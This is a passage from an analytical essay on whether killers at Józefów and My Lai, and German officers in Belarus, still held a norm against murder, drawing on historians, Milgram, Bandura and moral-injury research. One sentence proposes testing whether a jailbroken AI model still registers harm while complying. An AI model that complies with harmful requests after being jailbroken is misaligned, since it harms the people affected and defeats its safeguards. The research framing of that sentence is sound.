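Officers mostly left alone the men who had kept out of the killing. One of these men got extra guard duty and no promotion because his superiors considered him "no man". Buchmann told Trapp that he would not take part in further actions against Jews unless explicitly ordered to, and Trapp protected him until he went home to Hamburg that November. But once, when Trapp was absent and the local Security Police gave the orders, Buchmann gave way and led his men to a killing site. He and another man who did not shoot told the interrogators that they had businesses to return to and did not care about a police career. Buchmann added that he had known many Jews through his work.

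### Did the men hold the norm?

The American political scientist Daniel Goldhagen read the same files and came to a very different view of the killers. He and Browning argued about it at the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum in April 1996, and *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996) contains their talks.

Goldhagen maintained that an especially dangerous kind of antisemitism had become common sense in Germany well before Hitler. In his view, most Germans saw Jews as a powerful and unchangeable evil that the country had to remove. He argued that the Nazi state activated this belief and organised the killing, which the killers thought just and necessary. If he is right, the policemen may have accepted the rule against murder all their lives without ever applying it to Jews, and nothing in the situation at Józefów overrode it.

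Goldhagen's evidence is how the killers behaved when they had a choice. One member of the battalion testified that there were always enough volunteers for the firing squads, and that at Józefów there were too many. Photographs of the battalion's operations hung on a wall, and men ordered copies. His most striking example is a different group, the guards on a forced march from the Helmbrechts camp at the end of the war. An adjutant of Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, ordered them to stop killing. Over three weeks of marching, the guards killed 275 of the 580 Jewish women and none of the roughly 600 non-Jewish prisoners.

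Goldhagen also rejected the idea that the men had killed under pressure from their comrades. He argued that if most of them had disapproved of the killing, they would not have pressed one another into it. But this does not follow, because a man standing in that half-circle could see that nearly everyone stayed in line (a descriptive norm) and could easily mistake this for approval. If several hundred men all misread one another in this way, they would behave much as if they all approved.

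Browning accepted that many ordinary Germans had killed with little coercion, but disputed that they had wanted to. He cited Oswald Rufeisen, a witness with no reason to flatter them. Rufeisen was a Jew passing as a Pole who worked for eight months as an interpreter at a German police post in Mir, in Belorussia. Three of its thirteen men never joined the expeditions against Jews, and nobody bothered them. Some of the others were enthusiastic killers. But Rufeisen's impression was that the policemen regarded killing Jews as dirty, unlike fighting partisans, and preferred not to discuss it. This is the best evidence for Browning's view, though it comes from one man's memory of a small post.

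Browning's other comparisons are weaker. Fourteen young men from Luxembourg served in the battalion, and he treated them as a natural experiment because they had not grown up with German antisemitism. They did not shoot at Józefów because they were escorting the labourers to Lublin that day, but one German witness said they were present at every later action. Two of them wrote memoirs that boasted of small acts of sabotage but did not mention Jews, and nobody remembered the Luxembourgers refusing. Browning inferred from this silence that they had behaved like everyone else. He was more careful in his earlier study, where he declined to conclude anything from the policemen's silence about antisemitism.

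Browning also described a reprisal at the village of Niezdów in January 1943, when men of the battalion shot twelve to fifteen elderly Poles, mostly women, and then went to the cinema. The reprisal shows they could kill people who were not Jewish. But they had been killing for six months by then, so it is poor evidence of their state of mind in July 1942.

### What the testimony can settle

The policemen spoke to prosecutors some twenty years or more after the massacre. Admitting that they hated Jews would have strengthened the case against them, while describing disgust at the killing could win them sympathy. The interrogators hardly asked about antisemitism. Goldhagen therefore discarded any self-excusing statement that no other evidence supported. Browning objected that this left almost nothing except confessions of willingness, so the method could only confirm Goldhagen's theory.

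He gave the example of a policeman who told interrogators in 1964 that he remembered only a few minor deportations. Two days later the man came back uninvited and said the shooting at Józefów had repelled him so much that he deliberately missed the fourth man he was supposed to shoot. He said he wanted to unburden his conscience. His story excuses him a little, but it also places him in a firing squad he had just denied being part of, which makes it more believable than most.

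Many of the men hesitated to kill, which counts against the explanation that they had never held a norm protecting Jews. But hesitation does not prove a moral objection. Critics of Milgram have attributed the policemen's disgust to physical revulsion at the blood. Smeulers (2020), in *Milgram Revisited*, a review of the dispute over Milgram's experiments, replies that the disgust could equally have been moral and that nobody may ever know. Buchmann's objection was much more clearly moral, because he raised it with his superiors in advance, on the ground that the victims were unarmed women and children.

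It is harder to rule out that some men had once held the norm and given it up during nine years of Nazi rule, because nobody asked them about it in 1932 or on 12 July 1942, the day before the massacre. It is also harder to rule out that some had refrained from murder only because the law forbade it, since they too would have killed when the state told them to and lived quietly in Hamburg after the war.

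The men's behavior when no superior was watching is more revealing. Browning reports many stories of policemen who disobeyed orders during ghetto clearances by not shooting infants or people in hiding, and of men who shot in firing squads but held back on patrol when no one eager to kill was with them. A man who kills when his comrades can see him and refrains when they cannot is obeying the order while watched and following his own rule otherwise, as one would expect if the situation overrode a norm he still held. But these are also the stories a defendant would most want to tell, and most of the people who could have contradicted them were dead.

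The testimony therefore supports the view that some of the men overrode a norm they still held, but it doesn't settle whether most of them did. It also suggests that a man could stop holding the norm within months. A policeman who was sick in the forest in July and volunteered in the autumn may have still held it at the first shooting but not by the last.

### Comrades and the organisation

Browning's own explanation puts most weight on conformity. The battalion had to carry out the shooting even if some men stepped aside, so a man who refused left it to the others and risked being shunned in a foreign country where he had no one else. Refusing could also look like a reproach to the men who shot. Most of those who did not shoot avoided this by saying they were too weak, not too good. That protected them, and it let the others think of shooting as a sign of strength.

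The German sociologist Stefan Kühl argues in *Ordinary Organizations* (2014) that both Browning and Goldhagen missed the main point. He notes that members of armies, police forces and similar state bodies carried out more than 99% of the killings of Jews, and that, as far as he knows, hardly any of them went on killing privately after they left. People join such organisations and stay in them for many reasons, including pay, pressure, comradeship and belief, but superiors can assign members a task whatever their reasons for joining. In Kühl's view, Goldhagen wrongly assumed that the members' motives matched the organisation's goal, which cannot be true of the many non-German auxiliaries. He also thinks Browning listed many factors without explaining how they fitted together.

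Kühl's account explains well how men with such different attitudes came to do the same thing. It also explains why refusals were harmless to the regime, since men who pleaded illness, weakness or conscience did not obstruct the killing. The killers stopped when they left the police, but this is weak evidence for his account, because they lost their orders, weapons and legal cover at the same time. Their stopping also fits Goldhagen's view that antisemitism needed the state to activate it. At Józefów a man could decline to shoot and remain a policeman, so membership alone did not require him to kill. Kühl answers that the men often enforced the duty to kill on one another without orders from above, which comes close to Browning's argument about conformity. *Organisational reasons for the Holocaust*, a review of Kühl's book, likewise describes it as largely known material in an organisational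 framework.

### Does Milgram's laboratory explain Józefów?

Browning found only a partial match with Milgram's experiments. Trapp was a weak authority who wept and disowned his own orders, but he invoked a much stronger, distant one. As in the laboratory, more men stopped when they were close to the victims, and men disobeyed quietly when nobody supervised them. Many of the men said they had followed orders, but some admitted they had worried about what their comrades would think. Browning takes these admissions seriously because Milgram had noticed that people tend to deny conformity and prefer to plead obedience, which shifts the blame.

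The men at Józefów were less likely to follow others who refused than the participants in Milgram's laboratory were. In the laboratory, most participants refused to continue after the only two other teachers in the room did. At Józefów, about a dozen men stepped out and most of the rest still killed, perhaps because each man could also see several hundred who had not stepped out.

Smeulers answers several broader objections to using Milgram to explain mass atrocity. One is that the Holocaust was far more complex than an hour in a laboratory. She agrees, but points out that Milgram never claimed to have the whole explanation. Another is that the killers were under little pressure to obey, because no one can show that the SS executed men for refusing to kill Jews. She replies that some may have feared execution anyway, and that oaths, rank and the shame of seeming cowardly also put pressure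 on them.

Critics also argue that Milgram's participants were visibly torn, whereas many Nazi killers believed in what they were doing. Smeulers answers that people often adopt a justifying ideology after they have begun to kill, so later willingness does not rule out conflict at the start. This fits the change in the battalion after Józefów. It does not explain the men who were keen from the first day, and there were some if the testimony about surplus volunteers is accurate.

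The most serious difference is that the policemen knew they were killing people, whereas Milgram's participants thought they were helping science. Smeulers replies that the participants could hear the screams, and that in both cases an authority presented the harm as a means to a worthy end. She cites a Dutch experiment in which participants knew they were doing harm and obeyed at least as readily as Milgram's. But the experimenters in these studies did not ask anyone to kill.

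She defends Milgram by widening the meaning of obedience from following orders to accepting an authority's view of what is right. The wider definition fits much of life in Nazi Germany, but it fits Józefów awkwardly, since the authority in front of the men told them that he hated the task and that some of them need not do it. This breadth also makes the theory harder to disprove, because almost anything people do under a government could count as obedience.

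### Eight ways to avoid self-blame

The theory of moral disengagement focuses more on how people live with carrying out orders than on who gives them. Bandura (1999) argues in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* that moral standards do not restrain people automatically. They work through self-sanctions, such as guilt and self-contempt, which people have ways of preventing. Of the eight ways he describes, three change how the act looks, two blur who is responsible for it, one hides the damage, and two change how the victim looks.

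| Mechanism | How it works | Reserve Police Battalion 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Presents the harm as serving a good cause | Trapp reminds the men of the bombs falling on German women and children |
| Euphemistic labelling | Covers the harm with bland words | Does not fit the speech, since Trapp said that they would shoot people. Kühl notes that the Nazis called deportation "resettlement" |
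| Advantageous comparison | Sets the act beside something worse | No clear example on the day. Later duties seemed mild after Józefów |
| Displacement of responsibility | Puts the act down to whoever ordered it | Trapp insists that orders are orders. Most of the men later deny that they had a choice |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads the act over many people | Does not fit the forest, where each man had his own victim. Fits "only in the police cordon" |
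| Distortion of consequences | Ignores or plays down the damage | Hardly possible in the forest. Easier once trains took the victims out of sight |
| Dehumanisation | Treats the victims as less than human | A lieutenant admits to "a certain aversion" to Jews. The interrogators did not pursue the subject |
| Attribution of blame | Holds the victims responsible | Witnesses recall Trapp blaming Jews for helping partisans or for the boycott |

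Only some of these were available on the morning of 13 July, mostly from Trapp's speech. He offered the men a justification, an authority to blame and, if the witnesses remembered correctly, a reason to blame the victims. Nobody knows how many men accepted any of these. The division of labour and the trains to Treblinka, which made it possible to feel uninvolved, became part of the battalion's work later.

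The best evidence of dehumanisation at Józefów may be the case of a man who shot one person, then stopped when he found that his next intended victim came from Kassel. The familiar origin seems to have made the second person real to him, though he may simply have reached his limit.

A weakness of the theory is that it is easy to match an event to a mechanism. Bjärehed and Bjärehed (2026), in *Moral disengagement in psychiatric inpatient care for individuals who engage in self-injury*, apply the same list of mechanisms to hospital staff. They warn that their examples are hypotheses and that a restrictive measure alone does not show that anyone has disengaged. The same caution applies to Józefów, because a policeman's claim that he had no choice may have been a way to ease his conscience in 1942 or something he said for a prosecutor's benefit in 1964.

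### Cause or excuse

Most of the evidence for Bandura's theory comes from questionnaires. In the standard one, respondents, often adolescents, rate how far they agree with 32 statements that excuse bad conduct, four for each mechanism. People who agree more tend to be more aggressive. *The Effects of Emotional States and World Assumptions on Moral Disengagement* (Dolgikh, Almazova and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 47 studies of more than 43,000 children and adolescents, which found a consistent link with bullying. Another meta-analysis, cited in *Longitudinal Links of Individual and Collective Morality with Adolescents' Peer Aggression*, found that the link with aggression was almost twice as strong in adolescents as in children.

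It is less clear that there are eight separate mechanisms. Researchers usually average the answers into a single score, but in *Disengaging from Evil* a single factor fitted the full questionnaire poorly, and the researchers had to drop 11 of the 32 statements. *A Multi-Functional View of Moral Disengagement* tested new statements, written to match Bandura's four groups, on 136 people who had learned how their actions turned out. The answers fell into two clusters. One covered shifting responsibility and blaming the victim, and the other covered justifying the act and playing down the harm. The list probably works better as a list of excuses than as a description of eight distinct processes.

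The survey by Dolgikh and colleagues provides little evidence about war. They compared 98 teenagers from Belgorod, a Russian region under shelling, with 98 applicants to a selective Moscow school for gifted pupils. The Belgorod group agreed more with statements that shifted responsibility or played down harm. They also report that this group blamed victims more, but their table gives it a lower score than the Moscow group, 2.7 against 3.5. The study did not measure behaviour, and the groups differed in more than exposure to war, since the Moscow teenagers were competing for selective school places.

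The hardest question is whether the excuses come before or after the act. *Compliance Disengagement in Research* quotes Bandura and his colleagues as saying that people do not ordinarily do reprehensible things until they have justified them to themselves. A single survey cannot test this, because a child who bullied first and learned to excuse it later would give the same answers as one whose excuses led him to bully. According to *Bullying Perpetration, Moral Disengagement and Need for Popularity*, only a few studies have followed the same young people over time, and they found that moral disengagement predicted later bullying even after allowing for earlier bullying. This is some evidence that excuses cause wrongdoing, but in Bandura's theory wrongdoing also produces excuses, which make the next offence easier.

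Józefów fits the second half of that loop better than the first. If the men had already persuaded themselves that the killing was right, it is odd that so many were horrified, unless the horror was purely physical. More likely, pressure from comrades and superiors carried most of them through the first day with their self-blame at least partly intact, and their excuses and numbness grew as they went on killing. Browning similarly considers brutalisation an effect of the killing, not its cause, since most of the men had never seen combat.

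Some men may not have needed an excuse. One policeman told the interrogators that he had not thought about the matter at the time, and that only years later did he begin to consider that what he had done was wrong. Another, asked why he had not accepted Trapp's offer, answered that he had thought he could master the situation and that the Jews would not have escaped even without him. He was thinking about whether he could do the job. If these answers are honest, neither man thought of the norm against murder that morning, so no other motive had to overcome it.

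## My Lai and lasting guilt after killing

On 16 March 1968, American infantrymen killed several hundred unarmed villagers in My Lai, a hamlet of Son My village in South Vietnam. Some of the soldiers later described guilt that never left them. Psychologists call lasting distress of this kind moral injury. Some of the men probably still believed that killing civilians was wrong while they did it, but their guilt alone doesn't prove this, because it may have begun only afterward.

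### The massacre

Charlie Company, about a hundred men under Captain Ernest Medina, had been in Vietnam for three months and had lost men to mines and booby traps without fighting a battle. According to a PBS timeline, Medina told them the day before the attack that 250 to 280 enemy soldiers were hiding near the village and would outnumber them two to one. According to the army's later inquiry, led by Lieutenant General William Peers and summarised in Famous Trials' *The Son My Village Incident*, Medina's superior, Lieutenant Colonel Barker, had ordered his commanders to burn the houses, kill the livestock and destroy the food, and had given no instructions for protecting civilians. Medina embellished these orders, added an element of revenge, and led the men to believe that only the enemy would be in My Lai. Soldiers later disagreed about whether he had told them to kill women and children.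 He denied it, but his denial is weak evidence because the inquiry found, in findings also printed by Famous Trials, that he gave false testimony about how many civilians his company had killed.

The helicopters landed at about half past seven in the morning, and the soldiers met no resistance. They found women, children and old men, and shot them in their homes and fields, some of them in groups. Some soldiers raped women. Lieutenant William Calley, who led First Platoon, told a private, Paul Meadlo, to take care of a group of villagers, and Meadlo stood guard over them. Calley came back and asked why the villagers were still alive, and the two men shot them at close range. Later Calley, Meadlo and others shot many more people in an irrigation ditch. The Vietnamese government lists 504 dead, including people whom another company killed in a nearby hamlet. The US Army's count, which excludes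 that hamlet, is 347.

Several soldiers refused to take part, though none of them stopped the killing. Dennis Conti testified that Meadlo, in tears, tried to hand him his rifle and make him do the shooting. Conti said he told Meadlo that Calley should do it himself. At the ditch, Robert Maples and James Dursi refused Calley's order to fire.

Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot scouting for the operation, stopped some of the killing. He saw dead and wounded civilians from the air and landed by the ditch to ask the soldiers to help the survivors. He soon saw Americans advancing on villagers sheltering in a bunker. He landed between them and told his crew, Lawrence Colburn and Glenn Andreotta, to fire on the Americans if they shot at the villagers. He coaxed the villagers out, and other helicopters flew them to safety. Andreotta then climbed into the ditch and brought out a living child. Thompson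 reported the killing to his superiors, and an order to stop went out. EBSCO's *Calley Is Court-Martialed for My Lai Massacre* notes that the army did not properly investigate his accusations at the time, although they were accurate. Thompson belonged to a different unit and had not heard Medina's briefing, which may have made it easier for him to see the villagers as civilians.

The inquiry blamed the massacre mainly on the nature of the orders. The briefing can explain the first shots, since a man who expects only enemy soldiers may fire at the first figure that runs, but it can't explain the shooting of people who had been sitting under guard, some of them holding babies. By then the soldiers could see whom they were killing, so those killings must have come from obedience, revenge or contempt for the villagers.

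Some men in the company may already have been losing the norm. Two days before the massacre another soldier, Gregory Olsen, wrote to his father that men from the company had shot a woman working in a field and kicked her to death. He called it murder and said he was ashamed of having done nothing and had seen such things many times before. His letter is good evidence that at least one man in the company held the norm that week, and that others were breaking it with little hesitation.

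### What three of the killers said later

The public learned of the massacre in November 1969. Meadlo told CBS television that month that he had thought he was doing the right thing, partly because he had lost friends. He said he felt good right after the shooting, but that it was bothering him later that day. The day after the massacre, he had stepped on a mine and lost a foot, and comrades remembered him shouting that God had punished him and would punish Calley too.

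Varnado Simpson, a private in Second Platoon, admitted in 1969 to killing about ten people. He explained that the company had lost friends and regarded the villagers as the enemy or its helpers. Twenty years later he told a British documentary team that he had killed 20 to 25 people and mutilated some of them. He said he had shot a woman who seemed to be carrying a weapon, found that she had been carrying a baby, and then lost control of his mind. By then a stray bullet had killed his own young son. Simpson said that his son's face had looked like that of the child he had killed, and that this was his punishment. He could not forgive himself, and he took his own life in 1997.

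Calley told his court martial in 1971 that he had classed men, women and children alike as the enemy and did not feel he had done wrong. The court convicted him of murdering 22 people. President Nixon moved him to house arrest within days, and he served about three years. In 2009 he told a club in Columbus, Georgia, that he felt remorse every day. When asked why he had not stood up to his orders, he said he had been a second lieutenant and had followed them, "foolishly, I guess".

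### Moral injury and fear

The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay, who treated Vietnam veterans, introduced the idea of moral injury in 1994. *Defining Moral Injury* quotes his observation that veterans usually recover from horror, fear and grief once they are home, unless "what's right" has also been violated. In 2014 he defined moral injury as a betrayal of what's right, by someone who holds legitimate authority, in a high-stakes situation. On this definition, Meadlo's officers injured him by ordering the killing, and their betrayal of him matters most.

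In 2009 the psychologist Brett Litz and his colleagues shifted the emphasis to what a person has done or seen. They defined moral injury as the lasting harm that can follow from committing, failing to prevent or witnessing "acts that transgress deeply held moral beliefs and expectations". Under this definition, Olsen, who watched and did nothing, could have a moral injury. *Moral injury research at a crossroads* criticises this change for treating moral injury as damage inside one person's mind rather than a breakdown between soldiers and their leaders.

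Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) can develop after someone faces death or serious injury. The person relives the event, avoids reminders of it and stays on alert. *The therapeutic role of self-transcendence in moral injury recovery* describes these as fear responses, whereas a morally injured person is troubled by a wrong and thinks something like "I am unforgivable". A soldier who is terrified of loud noises after mortar fire may have done nothing wrong, while one who shot prisoners may never have been in danger. But PTSD and moral injury overlap. The diagnostic criteria for PTSD include persistent guilt and shame, and *Moral injury among U.S. combat veterans with and without PTSD and depression* found that veterans with probable PTSD or depression had two to three times the odds of reporting an event that violated their values.

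Moral injury is not a diagnosis, but American psychiatrists can now record it under a heading in their diagnostic manual for problems that deserve a clinician's attention without being mental disorders. In September 2025 the American Psychiatric Association changed that heading from "Religious or Spiritual Problem" to "Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem", according to the Human Flourishing Program (2025) at Harvard, which campaigned for the change. Mattson, VanderWeele and colleagues (2025), in *Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem*, include moral injury among the problems the heading covers. *Moral orienting systems* objects that a clinical label may blame the sufferer, when guilt and anger are often accurate responses to an organisation that has failed. My Lai supports the objection, since a clinical record of Meadlo's guilt would leave out Barker's orders and Medina's briefing.

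### Killing and later symptoms

Most of the evidence on killing comes from surveys led by Shira Maguen, a psychologist in San Francisco. She and her colleagues first analysed data that the American government had gathered from Vietnam veterans in the 1980s. According to UCSF's *Killing in war associated with PTSD and behavioral and adjustment problems* (2009), 47% of 1,200 veterans reported killing someone in combat or believing that they had. This group had more PTSD symptoms, more violent behaviour and more trouble at work and in relationships than the others. Maguen was surprised by how much smaller the effects of merely being in combat were, but said that the study could not explain why those who had killed fared worse.

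*The Impact of Reported Direct and Indirect Killing on Mental Health Symptoms* (Maguen, Lucenko and colleagues, 2010) found smaller effects among soldiers just back from Iraq. It used the screening records of 2,797 soldiers at one army medical centre, of whom 40% reported killing. After allowing for age, sex, education and other combat experiences, killing still predicted PTSD symptoms, drinking, anger and relationship problems, but not depression. The standardised coefficient for killing was 0.07 for PTSD symptoms, compared with 0.26 for a combined measure of being wounded, seeing bodies and watching people die. All the factors together explained 9% of the variation in PTSD symptoms. The effects of combat may fade over the years while those of killing persist, which would reconcile these results with the Vietnam data, but neither study followed the same people over time.

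The findings on suicide are also mixed. UCSF's *Killing in War Linked with Suicidal Thoughts Among Vietnam Veterans, Study Finds* (2012) reports that veterans with more experience of killing were twice as likely to have had suicidal thoughts, even after adjustment for PTSD, depression and combat. The plausible range is wide, from barely any increase to more than three and a half times the odds. Only PTSD was significantly linked to suicide attempts. *Killing in combat, mental health symptoms, and suicidal ideation* (2011) found that symptoms of depression and PTSD accounted for the link between killing and suicidal thinking among 2,854 soldiers back from Iraq.

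These studies show that people who have killed tend to be worse off, but the studies are poor evidence about broken norms. Soldiers learn that killing an armed enemy is permitted, and many believe it. The Iraq screening covered whether soldiers had killed in combat or had reason to believe that others had died because of their actions, but not who the dead were or whether the soldier thought the killing wrong. The 2012 study had separate questions about enemy fighters, prisoners, civilians, and women, children and old people, but combined the answers into one score.

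### How many are morally injured

In November 2023, Litz, Walker and colleagues, in *The prevalence of moral distress and moral injury among U.S. veterans*, directly asked a nationally representative sample of 3,002 veterans whether they had ever gone through something, during or outside military service, that violated their moral code. Of these, 44.7% said yes. Only 14% of those who said yes reported that the worst event was something they had done or failed to do. The others had seen or suffered someone else's wrongdoing. Those who reported an event then rated 14 symptoms, such as self-condemnation and loss of trust. Of all the veterans surveyed, 5.9% scored high enough to count as morally injured.

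Veterans who said they had broken their own moral code were the most likely to score above the threshold for moral injury. Of these 186 veterans, 35 (19%) did, compared with 5% of those who had witnessed a violation. But 124 of the 186, or two thirds, scored below even the lower threshold for "moral distress". Most people who believe they have broken their own moral code apparently don't suffer severely from it, at least by the time researchers ask them.

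The threshold is set statistically, at scores far above average, because there is no agreed clinical interview to check the questionnaire against. *Prevalence of moral injury in nationally representative samples*, by Maguen, Griffin and Pietrzak, used a different questionnaire and found moral injury in 6.5% of veterans who had been in combat. The rate was 4.1% among first responders and 7.3% among people working in healthcare. The similar figures for veterans are reassuring, but Litz and his co-authors point out that the second questionnaire took its threshold partly from PTSD, so the two surveys may not be counting the same people.

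### Treating guilt that may be deserved

Therapists have to decide whether a patient's guilt is justified. Standard treatments for PTSD often encourage patients to see that they are blaming themselves too much. In *Moral injury prevention and intervention*, Williamson, Kothari and colleagues (2025) warn that this may not suit people whose self-blame is justified, and they find no treatment good enough to serve as a standard.

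In Litz's therapy, adaptive disclosure, the therapist accepts that the patient may have done wrong and concentrates on repair. In the original form, the patient confesses to an imagined figure, such as a trusted relative, who is disappointed but wants the patient to make amends. Litz, Yeterian and colleagues (2024), in *A Controlled Trial of Adaptive Disclosure–Enhanced to Improve Functioning*, tested a version with letter-writing and compassion meditation. They randomly assigned 174 veterans to this version or to a therapy that deals only with present-day problems. Veterans given the new version did slightly better on daily functioning and moderately better on PTSD symptoms, but the advantage was gone at the three- and six-month follow-ups.

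Maguen's therapy, Impact of Killing, deals with killing directly and works towards self-forgiveness. *Psychotherapy for Impact of Killing During War* (Maguen, Gloria and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 100 veterans. Patients in both groups improved, but those who received Impact of Killing improved more than those in present-focused therapy on one of two main measures of functioning and on symptoms of PTSD and moral injury. The improvement in PTSD symptoms lasted six months, according to *Treating Moral Injury* (Angelo, 2026). The trials suggest that talking about the killing helps, but they cannot show what the patients believed when they killed.

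### Does guilt show that the norm survived?

The argument from guilt is that people feel guilty only about breaking standards they accept, so a killer who feels guilty must have accepted the standard against killing when he killed. At most, his guilt shows that he accepts the standard now. To infer from a man's guilt in 1989 that he accepted it in 1968, one has to rule out that he adopted it, or returned to it, in between.

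If moral injury requires an act against "deeply held" beliefs, then calling a veteran morally injured assumes that he held the belief at the time and can't be evidence that he did. The questionnaires record how a veteran sees the act now, and a soldier who saw nothing wrong in 1968 but has since changed his mind would probably answer as if he had always known it was wrong.

Such changes of mind are plausible. One of the Józefów policemen said he began to doubt what he had done only years later. Simpson's 1969 explanation, that the villagers were the enemy or its helpers, was missing from the story he told in 1989, in which the baby was the turning point. He may have been hiding his horror in 1969, or he may have come to see the villagers differently once he was no longer at war with them.

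Public condemnation could also produce guilt, or at least expressions of it, but the public did not condemn the men of My Lai equally. In 1971 polls, most Americans disapproved of the verdict against Calley, so he had little need to feign remorse in public, and as a defendant he had good reason not to. By 2009 his audience expected an apology. Neither his 1971 statement nor his 2009 apology is a reliable guide to what he thought in the village.

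Later losses are harder to interpret. Meadlo and Simpson both took a later misfortune as punishment, which suggests that they already believed they deserved to be punished. The loss may have sharpened an existing guilt. But the death of Simpson's son may also have taught him something about losing a child that he had not grasped at 19. In that case, his guilt would come more from what he learned as a father than from the norm he already held when he went to Vietnam.

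People can also feel guilty without having broken a norm. Some veterans in Maguen's trial were medics who could not save someone. Meadlo told CBS that before the shooting he had a friend's death on his conscience. Loyalty to that friend was part of why he fired, so we need to know what a person feels guilty about before inferring which norm they still held.

Some perpetrators report no guilt, as Calley did in 1971. They may never have accepted that the norm covered their victims, or they may have excused themselves in the ways Bandura describes. They may also feel guilt but not admit it. Angelo quotes Maguen saying that many veterans had never talked about killing because of shame and stigma. Two thirds of those who admitted breaking their own code were not badly distressed, so a lack of lasting distress is weak evidence that a person never held the norm.

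These sources cannot show what share of killers feel guilt, because researchers mostly study people who are suffering. Maguen's trial admitted only veterans with PTSD who were distressed about a death, and documentary makers can interview only those who agree to talk. The 2023 survey avoids part of this problem because it did not recruit through clinics. But it asked about symptoms only if a veteran said that something had violated his moral code, so a man who killed prisoners and saw nothing wrong with it would be counted with veterans who had no such experience.

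Guilt during the act is the best evidence that a killer still held the norm, because he has had no time to change his mind. Meadlo tried to give his rifle to someone else, which suggests that it mattered to him who did the killing and not only that he had to see it. His tears alone could have been horror at the blood, like the policemen's nausea in the forest at Józefów. Conti's account is also more credible than a killer's own, though he too had reasons to make himself look good. Signs during the act are the only comparable evidence that researchers could look for in a jailbroken AI model, by testing whether it still registers the harm while it complies.

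Guilt within hours or days is nearly as informative if somebody recorded it at the time. Olsen's letter is such a record, although he was ashamed of standing by, not of killing. Meadlo said that it was getting to him later that day, but this is weaker evidence because he said so 20 months afterward, when the story was already in the newspapers.

Guilt that appears only decades later is weak evidence about the original act. It is stronger evidence when others noticed signs of it earlier, as they did with Meadlo. Simpson's account of the baby, if true, suggests that he recognised the wrong at once and kept killing anyway, but it dates from 1989. There is no early sign of guilt for Calley, so his remorse in 2009 could mean either that he had suppressed the norm for forty years or that he took that long to apply it to the people he had shot.

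## People who refused and people who rescued

In early October 1941, Major Alfred Commichau, who commanded a German infantry battalion in occupied Belarus, ordered his three company commanders to kill all the Jews in their areas. First Lieutenant Hermann Kuhls began the shootings immediately. Captain Friedrich Nöll stalled for a few days and then had the order carried out. First Lieutenant Josef Sibille refused. The case is unusually close to an experiment because three men of similar rank received the same order in the same week.

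### Three commanders and one order

The battalion guarded an area well behind the front. Prescott, Beorn and colleagues explain in *Ordinary Soldiers*, a teaching case for American officers, that army leaders there spoke of Jews and partisans (armed irregulars behind the lines) as if they were the same people, although there was little partisan activity. Two weeks before Commichau's order, the regional command held a training conference at Mogilev, where officers watched troops demonstrate a village search. The troops found no partisans they could identify and instead shot 32 Jewish men and women.

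The three commanders' records, which come mostly from that study and from the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Case Study*, look like this:

| | Kuhls | Nöll | Sibille |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 33 | 43 | 47 |
| Earlier life | Not a veteran of the First World War, as far as the record goes | Teacher, First World War veteran | Teacher, First World War veteran |
| Nazi ties | Party member since 1929, also in the SS | Four years in the SA, the party's paramilitary force | Party member, local leader of the Nazi teachers' group |
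| Reputation | "Radical", openly antisemitic | Strict to some of his men, weak and indecisive to others | Too soft, according to fellow officers |
| Response | Obeyed at once | Ignored the spoken order, passed on the written one | Refused |

Kuhls is the easiest to understand, since nothing suggests that he thought the rule against murder protected Jews. Sibille and Nöll are harder to tell apart. Both were teachers in their forties who had fought in the previous war and had joined Nazi organisations. If anything, Sibille was the more prominent Nazi.

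In a letter to the prosecutor after the war, Sibille described "anxious hours and a sleepless night" before he decided. He wrote that he told Commichau by telephone that his company would shoot no Jews unless it caught them with the partisans. Commichau asked when he would be hard for once, and Sibille answered, "In this case, never." Commichau gave him three days, and he refused again. He said he could not ask decent German soldiers to dirty their hands, a reason that puts the honour of the shooters ahead of the lives of the victims. His family later suggested that he also had religious objections. Sibille was flattering himself to some extent, but he was a witness, not a defendant, and his company did not carry out the killings.

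Nöll first received the order by messenger and decided to ignore it. When a written order followed, he asked for volunteers. Nobody came forward, so he told his first sergeant, Emil Zimber, to carry out the order, and stayed away. According to HistoryNet, Nöll spoke of his "great confusion and agitation", and Zimber argued that Jews helped the partisans and were therefore a legitimate target.

There is unusually good evidence that Nöll knew he was doing wrong. German military law punished a soldier for obeying a criminal order only if he knew it was criminal, so Nöll had every reason to say at his trial that he had thought the order lawful, and he did. But he also said he had asked for written confirmation, hoping it would not come. The court in Darmstadt took this as proof that he had fully understood the order. He admitted knowing since the First World War that a soldier could refuse such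 orders. The judges concluded that he had obeyed out of fear, perhaps of looking weak or being taken for a political enemy. In 1956, after a retrial, they sentenced him to three years in prison and Zimber to two.

Nöll's case is therefore close to a pure situational override, at least up to the shooting. His actions before the killing show that he objected, so the evidence does not depend on remorse expressed years later. There is less evidence that the norm survived afterward. The court believed that Zimber had also been upset at the time, but in a 1954 letter he called the killings "old chestnuts of the war".

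### The men of Third Company

Zimber read the order to a platoon that had just come back from a night operation. The soldiers were indignant, but he told them that orders were orders and divided them into groups for shooting, guarding and rounding people up. They took the Jews of Krucha into the forest four or five at a time, and two soldiers fired at each person. Prescott and colleagues put the death toll at 114. Beorn's *A Calculus of Complicity* (2011) gives a minimum of 150. The court considered only 15 deaths proven.

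At Józefów, Major Trapp's men had to step forward to be excused from shooting, and about a dozen did. None of Nöll's men stepped forward when that was how they could volunteer to take part, but almost all of them carried out the task when Zimber assigned them to it. Few men in either unit were willing to stand out, so a great deal depended on whether the officer made them step forward to shoot or to refuse.

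A few men got out of the shooting. A sergeant named Leopold W. heard about the operation beforehand and asked Zimber to leave him out, saying it wasn't his thing and plenty of others would volunteer. Private Wilhelm Magel walked to the forest with a sergeant who had a doctorate in theology, and they discussed how to avoid shooting. By Magel's account he closed his eyes and did not aim, and the sergeant apparently missed on purpose too. They asked Zimber to relieve them, and he sent them back to guard the people waiting in the square. A local policeman shot the person they had missed. None of these men is known to have told Zimber that the killing was wrong, and none saved anyone.

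The rest of the company was subdued that evening. Its clerk thought that most of the men had carried out the order reluctantly, though some found it brutal but necessary. There is no reason to think that Sibille's soldiers were better men than Nöll's. They never had to decide whether to carry out the order, because their lieutenant had refused it.

### What refusal cost

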